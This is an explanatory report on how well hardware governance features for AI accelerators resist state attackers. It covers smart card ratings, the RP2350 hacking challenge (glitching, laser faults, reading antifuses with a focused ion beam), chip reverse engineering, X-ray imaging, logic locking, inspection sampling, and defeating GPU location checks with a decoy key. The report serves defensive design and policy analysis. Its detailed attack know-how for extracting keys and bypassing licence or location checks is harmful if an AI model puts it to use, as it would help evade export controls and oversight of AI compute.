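| Total | 17 | 13 | 30 points |

The attack scores 30 points, one short of the threshold, so the chip would miss the top rating. If an evaluator decided that the attack required several bespoke tools, it would score four more points and the chip would pass. This makes Infineon's 2010 position easier to understand. The company told CBS News that it had known about this type of attack from its own testing, and that independent tests had found it too demanding to affect many users.

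A "high" rating therefore means that a competent laboratory tried the attacks it knew and found that each took substantial resources. The scale has no upper limit, and a state can carry out attacks that score very high on it. An attack that gets the maximum points for time, expertise, samples and equipment, but uses no inside information, scores 50. The score covers the effort of repeating an attack, but not the effort of attacking 10,000 chips and returning them to use.

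Certificates also cover less than buyers tend to assume. Anderson mentions a smart card whose level 6 evaluation covered only the operating system, even though the chip it ran on had no real defence against microprobing. IOActive was baffled that a controller had just received EAL6+ even though its shield tracks were almost a micrometre wide, which is very coarse for current attack tools.

Laboratories can also miss flaws. Reuters' *Infineon says has fixed encryption flaw found by researchers* (2017) reported that a certified Infineon method for generating keys was mathematically weak. Cracking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $76 in rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key about $40,000. The attacker needed only the public key, not the chip. *EUCLEAK* (2024) describes another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic code, found by Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab. An attacker with a few minutes'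 access to a device could record emissions that revealed a signing key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 top-level evaluations.

Ratings go out of date as well. Anderson revised his assessment with each edition of his textbook. In 2001 he knew of no technology that could make a smart card resist a skilled and determined attacker. By the second edition defences had improved, and he wrote that attackers should expect a year's delay and costs of more than a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In 2019 he saw attackers catching up again, because security chips had mostly stayed at around 100 nanometres while laboratory tools kept improving. He expected the cost of cloning a card to fall into the tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps into the thousands.

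## The Raspberry Pi RP2350: reading secret bits from a commodity chip

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer that controls devices, which Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024 and sells for about a dollar. It resembles a logic-only governance feature more closely than a smart card does, because its defences are circuits and software on a chip made with an ordinary manufacturing process. It also stores its keys and security settings in antifuses, which much of the industry believed were very hard for an attacker to read. Raspberry Pi invited the public to break the chip, paid the people who succeeded and published their attacks.

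### The chip and the prize

The standard RP2350 loads its program at start-up from a separate memory chip, which anyone holding the circuit board can read or replace. To guard against replacement with secure boot, a company building a product around the RP2350 signs its program and burns a fingerprint of the matching public key into the antifuses. If the program must also stay secret, the company encrypts it and stores the decryption key in the antifuses. Other antifuse settings permanently disable the debug port, through which engineers inspect a running chip, and block reads of parts of the memory.

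The chip also has defences against glitching, described in *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025). Glitch detectors halt the chip when they sense a disturbance, and a small coprocessor double-checks sensitive steps and inserts random delays that make glitches hard to time.

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) required entrants to make a locked chip run unsigned code and use that code to read a 128-bit secret from the antifuses. The contest opened that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference whose 30,000 electronic badges contained the chip. Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?* offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed within 30 days. Nobody did, and *30,000 badges and still no hack?* announced that Raspberry Pi had doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

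Raspberry Pi received four valid entries in time and paid the full $20,000 for each. Its results post of January 2025, *Security through transparency*, describes all four.

- Aedan Cullen interrupted the antifuse memory's power supply while the chip was reading its settings. The chip picked up a wrong value, which switched the debug port and a pair of disabled processor cores back on.
- Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make the chip skip one instruction during a restart, so that it ran code without checking the signature. The glitch detectors were tuned to the chip's normal clock, and this part of the start-up ran on a slower one.
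- Kévin Courdesses fired a laser pulse into the back of the die. The chip checked the signature of a genuine program and then ran a different one.
- A team at the security firm IOActive read the antifuses directly, with a focused ion beam (FIB). It ran no code on the chip at all.

Outside the contest, Raspberry Pi had hired the security company Hextree to test the chip. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses to stop the chip from locking a page of antifuses. These pulses disturb such a small area that the glitch detectors can miss them.

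Courdesses built the laser system cheaply enough for a home workshop and published the design in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025). Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of such systems at under €1,000. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked and how much a laser attack would cost.

Cullen's entry may be the most worrying of the four for AI governance. Nobody can unset an antifuse, but Cullen reversed a "permanently disabled" setting without changing any stored bits, by causing the circuit that read the setting to misread it. A stored licence requirement would have the same weakness.

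### How IOActive read the antifuses

Older antifuses sat among a chip's wiring layers, and programming one left a change visible under an electron microscope. Modern antifuses are modified transistors, and writing a 1 punches through a layer of insulation inside the transistor. That layer can be as little as a nanometre thick, and an ordinary scanning electron microscope cannot resolve the damage.

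*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), the paper on IOActive's attack, reviews other ways to read the cells. A transmission electron microscope can show the damage, but each sample takes about a day and costs about $3,000, so reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars. A laboratory can also measure the cells electrically, one at a time, with tiny probes. This is affordable for a short key at a known position but too slow for a whole memory. Synopsys, which designed the RP2350's antifuse block, advertised that the state of its cells was "virtually impossible to detect", and at least one well-known security-testing firm assumed as a matter of policy that antifuses were safe.

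IOActive's team looked for the electrical effect of the broken insulation in an antifuse cell instead of the break itself. They stripped the chip down to the contacts, the small metal posts that connect the cells to the wiring above, and scanned the surface with an ion beam, which leaves positive charge on it. The contact looks bright if the cell holds a 1, because the charge drains through the broken insulation, and dark if it holds a 0, because the charge cannot drain. Failure-analysis engineers have long used this effect, known as passive voltage contrast, to find faults. The difference in brightness was large enough for software to read the bits from the image.

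Each contact serves two cells, so the attack recovers only the OR of their bits. A dark contact means that both cells hold 0, and a bright one means that at least one holds 1, but the image doesn't show which.

The protection this gives a key depends on what is stored next to it. The RP2350 sets read permissions page by page, so a designer will often give a key its own page and leave the rest of the page blank. Each partner cell then holds 0, and the image reveals the whole key. The white paper *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) adds that even when both cells are in use, the image may narrow the possibilities enough for a computer to try them all. That seems unlikely for a 128-bit key stored beside unrelated random data. On average, a quarter of the contacts would be dark, which would reveal 32 bits of the key. Each of the other 96 bits would be a 1 with probability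 two thirds, leaving about 88 bits of uncertainty, far too many for an ordinary laboratory to search.

The work was quick and fairly cheap. Working out the memory's layout took two practice chips and about three days. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks for the groundwork, then one to two days for each target chip. Most of the time per chip goes to preparation, since reading a key takes only a few hours on the FIB. The machine costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of thousands a year to run, but the University of Washington rents one for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for an operator. Five hours with an operator would cost about $1,800.

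One target chip is enough in principle, though the team advises having spares. In one early test, a different way of removing material set every antifuse in the array to 1.

The attack read stored data and did not alter a working circuit. The team never used the FIB to cut or join wires, and the chip was beyond repair long before they applied the beam. Preparing a chip that must still run afterwards is a different task, so IOActive's day of preparation is a poor basis for estimating the cost of editing an accelerator, though some estimates use it.

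The chip is dead and unpowered throughout the attack, so most of its other defences, including glitch detectors, memory locks and random delays, have no effect. Zonenberg and colleagues also expect active shields to make little difference, since the attacker removes the shield along with the rest of the wiring.

### Repairs and later attacks

At the end of July 2025, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a revised chip, the A4, which fixed the weaknesses that Cullen, Muench, Courdesses and Hextree had found. Raspberry Pi made the fixes by changing only some of the wiring layers, which also hold the start-up program, and it withdrew its remaining stock of the original version. The fix for the weakness Cullen found appears to have worked. Bits and Bytes Security (2026) had to use an original chip to repeat the attack because newer ones resist it.

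The A4 did not fix the antifuse read-out. Raspberry Pi instead advised customers to store each secret bit with its opposite in the paired cell. Every pair then contains exactly one 1, so all the contacts look bright and the image reveals nothing about the secret. An attacker would have to read the two cells of a pair separately. Zonenberg and colleagues at IOActive believed that FIB edits could make this possible, but reported in August 2025 that their first attempt had failed.

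In case an attacker succeeds, Raspberry Pi also recommended storing a much larger block of data and computing the key from all of it with a hash function, whose output changes completely if even one input bit is wrong. Suppose the block has 2,048 bits and the attacker misreads 1 percent of them, or about 20. There are more ways to place 20 errors among 2,048 bits than there are 128-bit keys, so the attacker could not find the right combination by trial and error unless the image showed which readings were doubtful. The method needs no new hardware and would add almost no cost to a governance feature.

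Zonenberg and colleagues prefer a more thorough fix, in which the chip encrypts the antifuse contents using a circuit hidden among millions of other gates. An attacker would then also have to find and understand that circuit. This gives limited protection against a state if the encryption key is wired into the logic. Every chip of that design then has the same key, so a laboratory that finds it once can decrypt the antifuse contents of all of them.

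In September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, described in *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* how it recovered a secret from an A4 set up as in the original contest. The chip's glitch detectors were at their highest sensitivity and debugging was permanently disabled, but the chip had a register through which trusted software could turn debugging back on. The researchers located the register by the faint glow of its transistors and used laser pulses to set two of its bits. Their equipment cost about $250,000, while a laser system like the one that beat the original chip costs less than €1,000. They also had to open the package from the back, but their chip still worked afterward, unlike IOActive's.

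One defence has held up better. Alongside the A4, Raspberry Pi launched a second $20,000 challenge, this time for a side-channel attack on the code that decrypts programs at start-up. That code splits sensitive values into random shares, a method that Ishai, Sahai and Wagner formalised. Nobody had won after three months, when Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) extended the deadline. Nobody had won after almost six months either, and Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) made the task easier by switching off another layer of protection and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. This is encouraging, but $20,000 buys only a few weeks of a specialist's time, and a state could spend a thousand times as much.

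### From a one-dollar chip to an accelerator

IOActive chose the RP2350 because it was cheap, was sold openly without confidentiality agreements, and had a large antifuse memory that buyers could program themselves. An AI accelerator may have a large enough memory, but it meets none of the other conditions.

The RP2350 and Nvidia's H100 differ most obviously in process generation. The RP2350 has 40-nanometre features and eight metal layers, while the H100 belongs to the 5-nanometre class and has more layers of much finer wiring. When Raspberry Pi announced the results, IOActive had not tried any other process or antifuse design, but Zonenberg and colleagues argue that the physics applies broadly across processes and designs. The beam only has to distinguish adjacent contacts, which is easier than the circuit edits EAG reports at 7 nanometres. Antifuse cells also have to withstand a high programming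 voltage, so they probably shrink less than the logic around them. Stripping the H100 to exactly the right depth would be harder, because its thinner layers leave less room for error.

A different antifuse design could make the bits easier or harder to read. If each cell has its own contact, the ambiguity disappears and the image shows every bit. Some chips instead use electrical fuses, in which a current permanently changes a thin strip of conductor, and an electron microscope can show which fuses have blown. An accelerator with such fuses would be easier to read than the RP2350, while one that encrypts its stored keys would be harder.

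Packaging is less of an obstacle here than in attacks that have to keep the chip working. The H100's die is roughly 150 times the area of the RP2350's and sits face down beside its memory stacks, so a laboratory would have to detach it before working through the wiring. Only the small area with the antifuses has to survive, so the laboratory could break almost everything else in the process.

The lack of blank chips to practice on may be a bigger problem for the attacker. IOActive worked out the memory layout by writing its own patterns into blank RP2350s and looking for them in the images. A state that buys finished accelerators may not be able to write to the antifuses. In that case, it would have to look for values it already knows, such as a serial number that the chip reports to software, or trace the memory's wiring. Ruining ten accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $300,000, about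 as much as a FIB. A state could easily afford that, though it would be a serious expense for a security firm.

The RP2350 result removes the main reason for assuming that nobody can read an H100's antifuses, although it does not prove that anyone can. A designer who expects a state attacker should plan for the contents to become known.

### What a destroyed chip's key is worth

No chip survives this attack (y = 0 in the cost formula for unlocking a fleet), so it cannot directly produce a working, unlocked accelerator. The attack can help a state only through the information it yields, and the value of that information depends on what the designers stored in the antifuses.

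| Contents of the antifuses | What a state gains by reading one chip |
|---|---|
| Public key for checking licences | Nothing, because the key is not secret |
| Secret licence key, different on each chip | Forged licences for a chip that no longer works |
| Secret licence key, the same on all chips | Forged licences for every chip |
| Firmware decryption key, the same on all chips | Readable firmware, in which to look for flaws |
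| Signing key, different on each chip | One genuine identity that any computer can use |

Shared keys are the dangerous ones, because a state that ruins one chip to extract its key gets a class break, an attack that works on every chip with that key. A regulator also has no good response, since cancelling the key would shut out every honest owner. Companies often have a practical reason to share keys anyway, because the simplest way to send the same encrypted firmware to all their customers is to put the same decryption key in every chip.

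If each chip has a unique key, the state must pay to extract every key separately. Suppose the laboratory work costs $5,000 a chip and each accelerator costs $30,000. Reading 10,000 keys would then destroy 10,000 accelerators and cost $350 million, on top of the research. A regulator that learns of a theft can also cancel one key without affecting anyone else. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend unique keys for this reason, or public-key methods that leave no valuable secret on the chip, as in Petrie's off-switch.

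A key unique to one chip can still be useful after that chip is gone. If the owner of a valuable AI model sends it only to accelerators that prove they are genuine, one stolen key may be enough to obtain the model. A state could also use the key to sign false usage reports or to make another machine pass as the missing accelerator, for instance to fake its location. If the regulator checks for duplicates, each key covers for only one machine, so at the prices above, every hidden accelerator costs an extra $35,000, which is burdensome but not prohibitive.

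The state may not have to destroy any working accelerators. IOActive's method works on an unpowered chip and needs only the part that holds the antifuses, so the key could still be read from an accelerator that has failed in service. Large data centres regularly lose accelerators to ordinary faults. A regulator that relies on unique keys would therefore have to cancel the key of every chip reported broken and collect the chip. Inspectors would also have to check that the chips still sending reports exist.

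Unique keys also deter less when an attacker can read them without destroying the chip, as Cullen did with the original RP2350 and Ledger's researchers did with the A4. A state attacking an accelerator would try such methods first and strip the die only if they failed.

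## Imaging a whole chip layer by layer

IOActive needed pictures of only one small block of memory to read the RP2350's secrets. An attacker who wants to bypass a licence check needs a map of the circuit around it, and on an accelerator like Nvidia's H100 that circuit lies somewhere among 80 billion transistors. Engineers call this mapping hardware reverse engineering.

### From a die to a list of gates

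Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers on the subject and describe how a laboratory recovers a circuit in five stages.

The first is preparing the samples. After decapsulation, the laboratory often cuts one die in half to see how thick its layers are and what they are made of. It then delayers another die. The surface has to stay flat, and the operator has to stop at the right depth, because going slightly too far damages the next layer.

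An electron microscope then photographs each exposed layer. Its field of view is so small that a single layer of a chip smaller than a fingernail can take thousands of overlapping pictures. Software stitches each layer's pictures into one image, then stacks these images so that each wire lines up with its connections above and below.

In the fourth stage, software identifies the wires, the transistors and the vias, which are the vertical connections between layers. This is easier because designers build most digital logic by repeating standard cells, ready-drawn patterns that each perform one small operation. A typical library holds only a few hundred types, and once the software can recognise a type, it can find every copy. It then traces the wires between cells and produces a netlist, a list of all the gates and their connections.

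Mistakes at one stage carry over to the next. A speck of dust can hide a row of cells, and two thin wires that blur together in an image become a short circuit in the netlist. Karadağ and colleagues therefore say that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip. They estimate that the preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars.

Even with a perfect netlist, which researchers call a "sea of gates", an attacker has to work out which gates check the licence.

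### Forty planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliably such pictures reveal hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits, such as a hidden off-switch. The test used four chips that Moos had already designed and had manufactured, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so a "red team" altered the design files at ten random places per chip. A "blue team" then had to find where each chip differed from its file.

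At four of the ten places, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler. At the other six, it had a different type of cell from the one in the file. The blue team photographed only the lowest layer, which contains the cells, after removing the silicon from the back.

| Feature size | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
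| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It missed three replaced cells, all on the 28-nanometre chip, where the images were noisier. Dust and debris caused about a third of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the team expected better results with a clean room and microscopes built for photographing chips.

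In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images to test whether better equipment would be enough. They averaged many copies of each cell type to remove noise, then found all the planted changes by comparing every cell with these averages. They also found that some cell types with different functions look identical from the back, however clean the image. Most of these pairs are opposites, in which one cell outputs 1 where the other outputs 0. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, more than any of the older ones, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow as features shrink. The red team had picked its changes at random, but a saboteur who knew about these pairs could use them deliberately.

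### Scaling up to an accelerator

These four chips are much smaller than an H100, whose die measures 814 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about 30,500 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph a single layer of an H100. Fifteen layers would take 52 microscope-years. At $100 an hour, the imaging would cost about $46 million, close to the $50 million research cost used in the first example of the fleet-cost formula.

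The estimate is rough. Smaller features need higher-resolution images, and halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels. But the upper wiring layers are coarse enough to scan faster, and a state could buy purpose-built microscopes. The time needed for imaging and stitching grows with the die's area and number of layers. Delayering time grows less, though a large die is harder to keep flat. With fifty microscopes, imaging would take about a year.

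The cost of working out what a circuit does depends on how complex its design is. Anderson quoted a price of 30 cents a gate for Chinese firms. At that rate, and assuming four transistors to a gate, analysing the whole H100 would cost $6 billion. Nobody would need to pay that much, because most of the chip is memory and copies of the same computing core. Petrie's licence-checking block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so analysing it would cost less than $3,000. At the H100's average density, the block would fit in a square about 20 micrometres on a side.

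Finding that square therefore takes the most work, but an attacker can look for landmarks. The licence check has to connect to a memory that holds its public key, and antifuse memory forms a regular grid that is easy to spot in an image. An attacker can also examine a chip while it is running. Ledger's researchers found the register that unlocked the RP2350 by the faint glow of its transistors. If such clues narrow the search to one square millimetre, photographing fifteen layers with one microscope takes a little over three weeks.

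### Looking through the chip with X-rays

Attackers and inspectors would both like to see inside a die without destroying it. X-rays pass through a chip, but no lens can focus them finely enough to show a modern transistor. Ptychography uses software instead of a lens to form the image. The beam scans the chip in small, overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern of X-rays each spot scatters. The software calculates which structure would produce all these patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

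In *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024) report the sharpest result, a resolution of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre generation, which was enough to show individual transistors. Their main obstacle had been a slight wobble in the beam, which they overcame by taking many short exposures and sorting them by beam position.

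However, the researchers used a focused ion beam (FIB) to cut a piece less than 5 micrometres wide out of the chip, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that the scan took 40 hours. Aidukas and colleagues report a speed of 14,000 resolution elements per second. If each element is a cube 4 nanometres wide, the scan covered 3.2 cubic micrometres an hour, or about 130 in total.

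Suppose the circuits of an H100 fill a slice 5 micrometres thick. The slice has a volume of about 4 billion cubic micrometres, so scanning it at that speed would take roughly 144,000 years. Physics Today reports that an upgrade to the Swiss X-ray source could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, which would reduce the scan to 3,600 years. Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, hope that X-ray sources will one day deliver 10,000 times the flux available in 2022. Even if the 2024 method became 10,000 times faster, the scan would take about 14 years.

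Imaging only a square 20 micrometres wide, the size of Petrie's block, would take 26 days at the 2024 speed and less than a day after the upgrade.

Levi and Aeppli themselves tilt the chip and rotate it in the X-ray beam, which lets them zoom in on one region of a larger die without cutting it out. Imaging an area 40 micrometres wide on a 16-nanometre chip took 60 hours at a resolution of 19 nanometres. The X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, and a die is normally several hundred micrometres thick, so an attacker would first have to grind away most of the silicon. Chips can survive this, as the back-side attacks on smart cards showed.

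Progress towards whole chips has been slower than researchers hoped. USC Viterbi's *In the News* (2017) describes a project that aimed to image a square centimetre within 25 days, at a resolution finer than 10 nanometres. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) says that such methods were still too slow for large-scale inspection. *BeST* (2026) describes work that again targeted one selected region, on a 40-nanometre microcontroller thinned from the back.

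Reconstructing the image can take longer than scanning the chip. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, scanning a sliver of a 16-nanometre chip took 12.5 hours, but the main step of the standard reconstruction took 362 hours on eight graphics processors.

All these experiments depend on a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces very bright X-rays. Many large states have one. Laboratory instruments have much coarser resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes one that can image features as small as 160 nanometres, which is fine enough to show the upper wiring of an AI chip but not its transistors.

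### How far software has taken over

People once traced circuits on printed photographs, but software now does most of this work, and recent research relies on machine learning. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that neural networks identify complex structures better than older image-processing methods.

Training the networks requires many labelled images, which are scarce because labelling by hand is slow and companies rarely let researchers publish images of their chips. A network trained on one chip also tends to do poorly on another, because materials and shapes differ. To address these problems, researchers have generated artificial images from design files or adapted general-purpose image models.

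Karadağ and colleagues think that fully automatic recognition will remain unrealistic and that people will have to keep correcting the results. They base this on papers published up to December 2025, nearly all by groups that had too few chip images. A state could get more images because it can buy as many chips as it likes, ignore the copyright and, if it has a chip factory, make test chips whose layout it already knows. Software trained on those test chips would not transfer perfectly to a foreign accelerator, but it would start from a better position than any university's software.

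Published research also lags far behind current manufacturing. Most of the papers that name a process deal with chips made at 180 to 28 nanometres. Only four cover the type of transistor that the H100 uses, and none covers the type that has since begun to replace it. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers. Published research is therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory can do.

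### What firms and states have done

Commercial laboratories work on newer chips because chipmakers and patent lawyers pay them to. In September 2023, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and concluded that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made its processor on a 7-nanometre process. A year later, Reuters reported that TechInsights had found a die made by Taiwan's TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator. These teardowns show that opening the most advanced chips and examining their layers is an ordinary commercial service. They do not prove that anyone has recovered an accelerator's netlist, because identifying a process or a manufacturer requires close study of only a few small areas.

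East Germany went further and copied a whole processor. The American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) released the MicroVAX processor in 1985, and Western export controls barred its sale to the Eastern bloc. In August 1989, the state electronics combine in Erfurt gave the country's leader, Erich Honecker, the first samples of its copy, the U80701. By then, DEC's engineers had etched a message in Russian onto a later chip, intended for anyone who copied it.

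The copy came about four years after the original. A similar delay would protect a governance feature for most of its life, since four years is slightly longer than Petrie and Aarne expect an accelerator to remain useful at the frontier. But an attacker might need less time, because much of East Germany's effort went into learning to manufacture the chip. A state that wants to disable a licence check already has the chips and needs only a map of their circuits.

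### Keeping the design secret

If mapping takes a year and the accelerators are useful for three, the state loses about a third of their value because the design was kept secret. That delay is useful, but it happens only once per design, because the same map works for every chip of that design. If the designer reuses the security block in its next product, mapping that product takes less time. Two techniques are meant to make the map harder to obtain.

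#### Camouflage

A camouflaged circuit contains cells that look the same but do different things, so a picture does not reveal the circuit's function. Dorschel and colleagues found that ordinary cell libraries already contain a few pairs of such cells by accident, which suggests that a designer could get a little camouflage without special manufacturing.

Nobody has published a test of camouflage on an AI accelerator. An attacker could get around camouflage in at least two ways. One is to use electron microscopy, some forms of which show differences in the treated silicon as well as in its shape. Dorschel and colleagues expect these to distinguish some of the look-alike cells. They consider the method too expensive for a whole die, but a licence check occupies a tiny part of one. An attacker with a working chip can also feed it inputs and see which guess about the hidden cells fits its outputs.

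#### Logic locking

Logic locking makes a circuit work correctly only with a secret key. In the simplest version, the designer picks a wire that carries a bit w and inserts a gate that outputs w ⊕ k, where k is one bit of the key. The gate passes w on unchanged if k is 0 and flips it if k is 1. The designer adjusts the neighbouring circuits so that either value of k could be correct, and images of the chip don't show which one is. The company loads the key after manufacture.

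Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, stresses that a long key does not by itself guarantee security. A 128-bit key has far too many possible values to try one by one, but researchers showed that the "SAT attack", named after a type of logic-solving software, can rule out many keys at once. The attacker needs the netlist and a working chip. The software looks for an input for which different keys would produce different outputs. The attacker then runs that input on the chip and rules out every key that would not produce the chip's output. If each test ruled out half the remaining keys, 128 tests would be enough.

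Designers can build locks so that each answer an attacker gets rules out only a few possible keys. But a wrong key then usually spoils the output for only a few inputs, so a nearly correct key may be enough for the attacker. Karimian also lists attacks that remove the lock or extract the key physically.

Locking is most useful against a factory that has the design but has never held a working chip. A state that owns accelerators has thousands of working chips, each with the correct key inside, possibly in antifuses like those that IOActive read. In the simplest scheme, every chip of a design has the same key, so extracting it from one chip defeats the locking on all of them. A state that only wants to tie one wire to "run" may not need the key if it can find that wire in the netlist.

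Both techniques raise the research cost, F, but not the cost of each further chip. A designer should therefore assume that a state will eventually have the map, and choose defences that still work even then.

### Checking a sample of chips

Inspectors can use the same imaging. A state that imports accelerators could check them for a hidden off-switch, and a regulator could check whether the owner has rewired the licence check. Either could photograph a sample of chips and compare the images with the agreed design. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* describes this as a kind of forensics. In a small test, Levi and Aeppli added a flaw to a design file, and the difference from their X-ray image of the chip was obvious.

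Blockchain developers have a similar problem because they often rely on secure processors whose makers they must trust. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from one of their workshops, looks for a test that does not depend on the manufacturer's honesty and assumes that any such test destroys the chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) proposes publishing the design so that others can check chips against it, which is also the idea behind open-source guarantee hardware.

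How many chips the inspectors must destroy depends on where the change was made. A factory prints circuits through masks, so a Trojan in a mask appears in every chip printed with it, and a single sample can expose it. An owner with a FIB can alter just some of the chips. If a share q of the fleet is altered and inspectors pick n chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is about

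1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one chip in ten has been altered, a sample of 29 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip, and at $30,000 per chip it costs $870,000. The same chance takes 299 chips and about $9 million if only one in a hundred has been altered. The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, because the owner would hand over unaltered ones.

X-rays might eventually let inspectors return the chips, but both the thinning and the radiation can damage them. Aidukas and colleagues were still working to reduce the radiation damage in 2025.

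An inspector looking for a hidden off-switch has to examine the whole die, because a Trojan could be anywhere, whereas an attacker can stop after finding the licence check. At the speed of the Red Team study, the cell layer alone would take three and a half microscope-years and cost about $3 million. That is affordable once per design, but hardly for 299 samples. A search for owners' edits could concentrate on the licence check and its wiring.

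Imaging the 28-nanometre chip also produced about 245 false alarms per million cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce 245,000, and checking them at a minute each would take one person about two years of full-time work. Photographs of the cell layer would also miss a Trojan made entirely by rerouting wires in the layers above.

Designers could make the inspection easier by leaving out the look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues did this for a 28-nanometre processor, its area grew by 0.013 percent and its timing worsened by less than 0.05 percent. A saboteur could still insert such a cell, but it would no longer match the design file at that location. Camouflage prevents inspectors as well as attackers from telling cells apart, so a treaty that relies on sampling would have to do without camouflage.

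The design file presents a similar conflict, because inspectors need it for the comparison but it would save a hostile state the year it would otherwise spend reconstructing the design. Inspectors could instead compare the sample with a trusted chip from the same production run. This would reveal an owner's later edits without disclosing the file, but it would miss a Trojan that the factory had put into both chips.

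## Location checks for AI chips: the secret key inside the GPU

Inspectors can only sample chips they can find, and many AI chips are not at the location listed in their export paperwork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power China had. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route, in which a shell company legally imports GPUs (the type of AI accelerator Nvidia sells) into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was no evidence of any diversion, but Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports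 that he told senators on 3 December 2026 that the smuggling was real.

Location verification would let a regulator check where a chip is after its sale. The leading method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message.

### Turning a delay into a distance

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and notes the time. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time caps the distance:

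d ≤ v·t/2

Here t is the time between challenge and reply, v is the speed of the signal, and the 2 is there because the signal travels both ways.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore pings a GPU that is supposed to be in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so assuming the signal used fibre would tighten the limit to 400 kilometres. But a state could build a faster radio link, so it is safer to assume the speed of light in a vacuum.

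The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early. A fast reply therefore proves that whatever signed it is nearby, while a slow one proves little, since the network may have been busy. Using several landmarks can narrow the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, gives about 50 miles. At fibre speed, a 20-mile distance adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so small irregularities in the network can affect the estimate. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* warns that smugglers could put chips in places where the estimate is ambiguous, such as near a border.

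Satellite positioning would be more precise, but according to Transformer its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

### The decoy

The reply time shows only how far away the key is. If the owner extracts the private key from a GPU, a cheap computer in Malaysia can sign the challenges on time while the GPU runs in China. One such computer could hold the keys of thousands of GPUs and answer for all of them. More landmarks would not help, because they would all correctly measure the distance to the computer in Malaysia.

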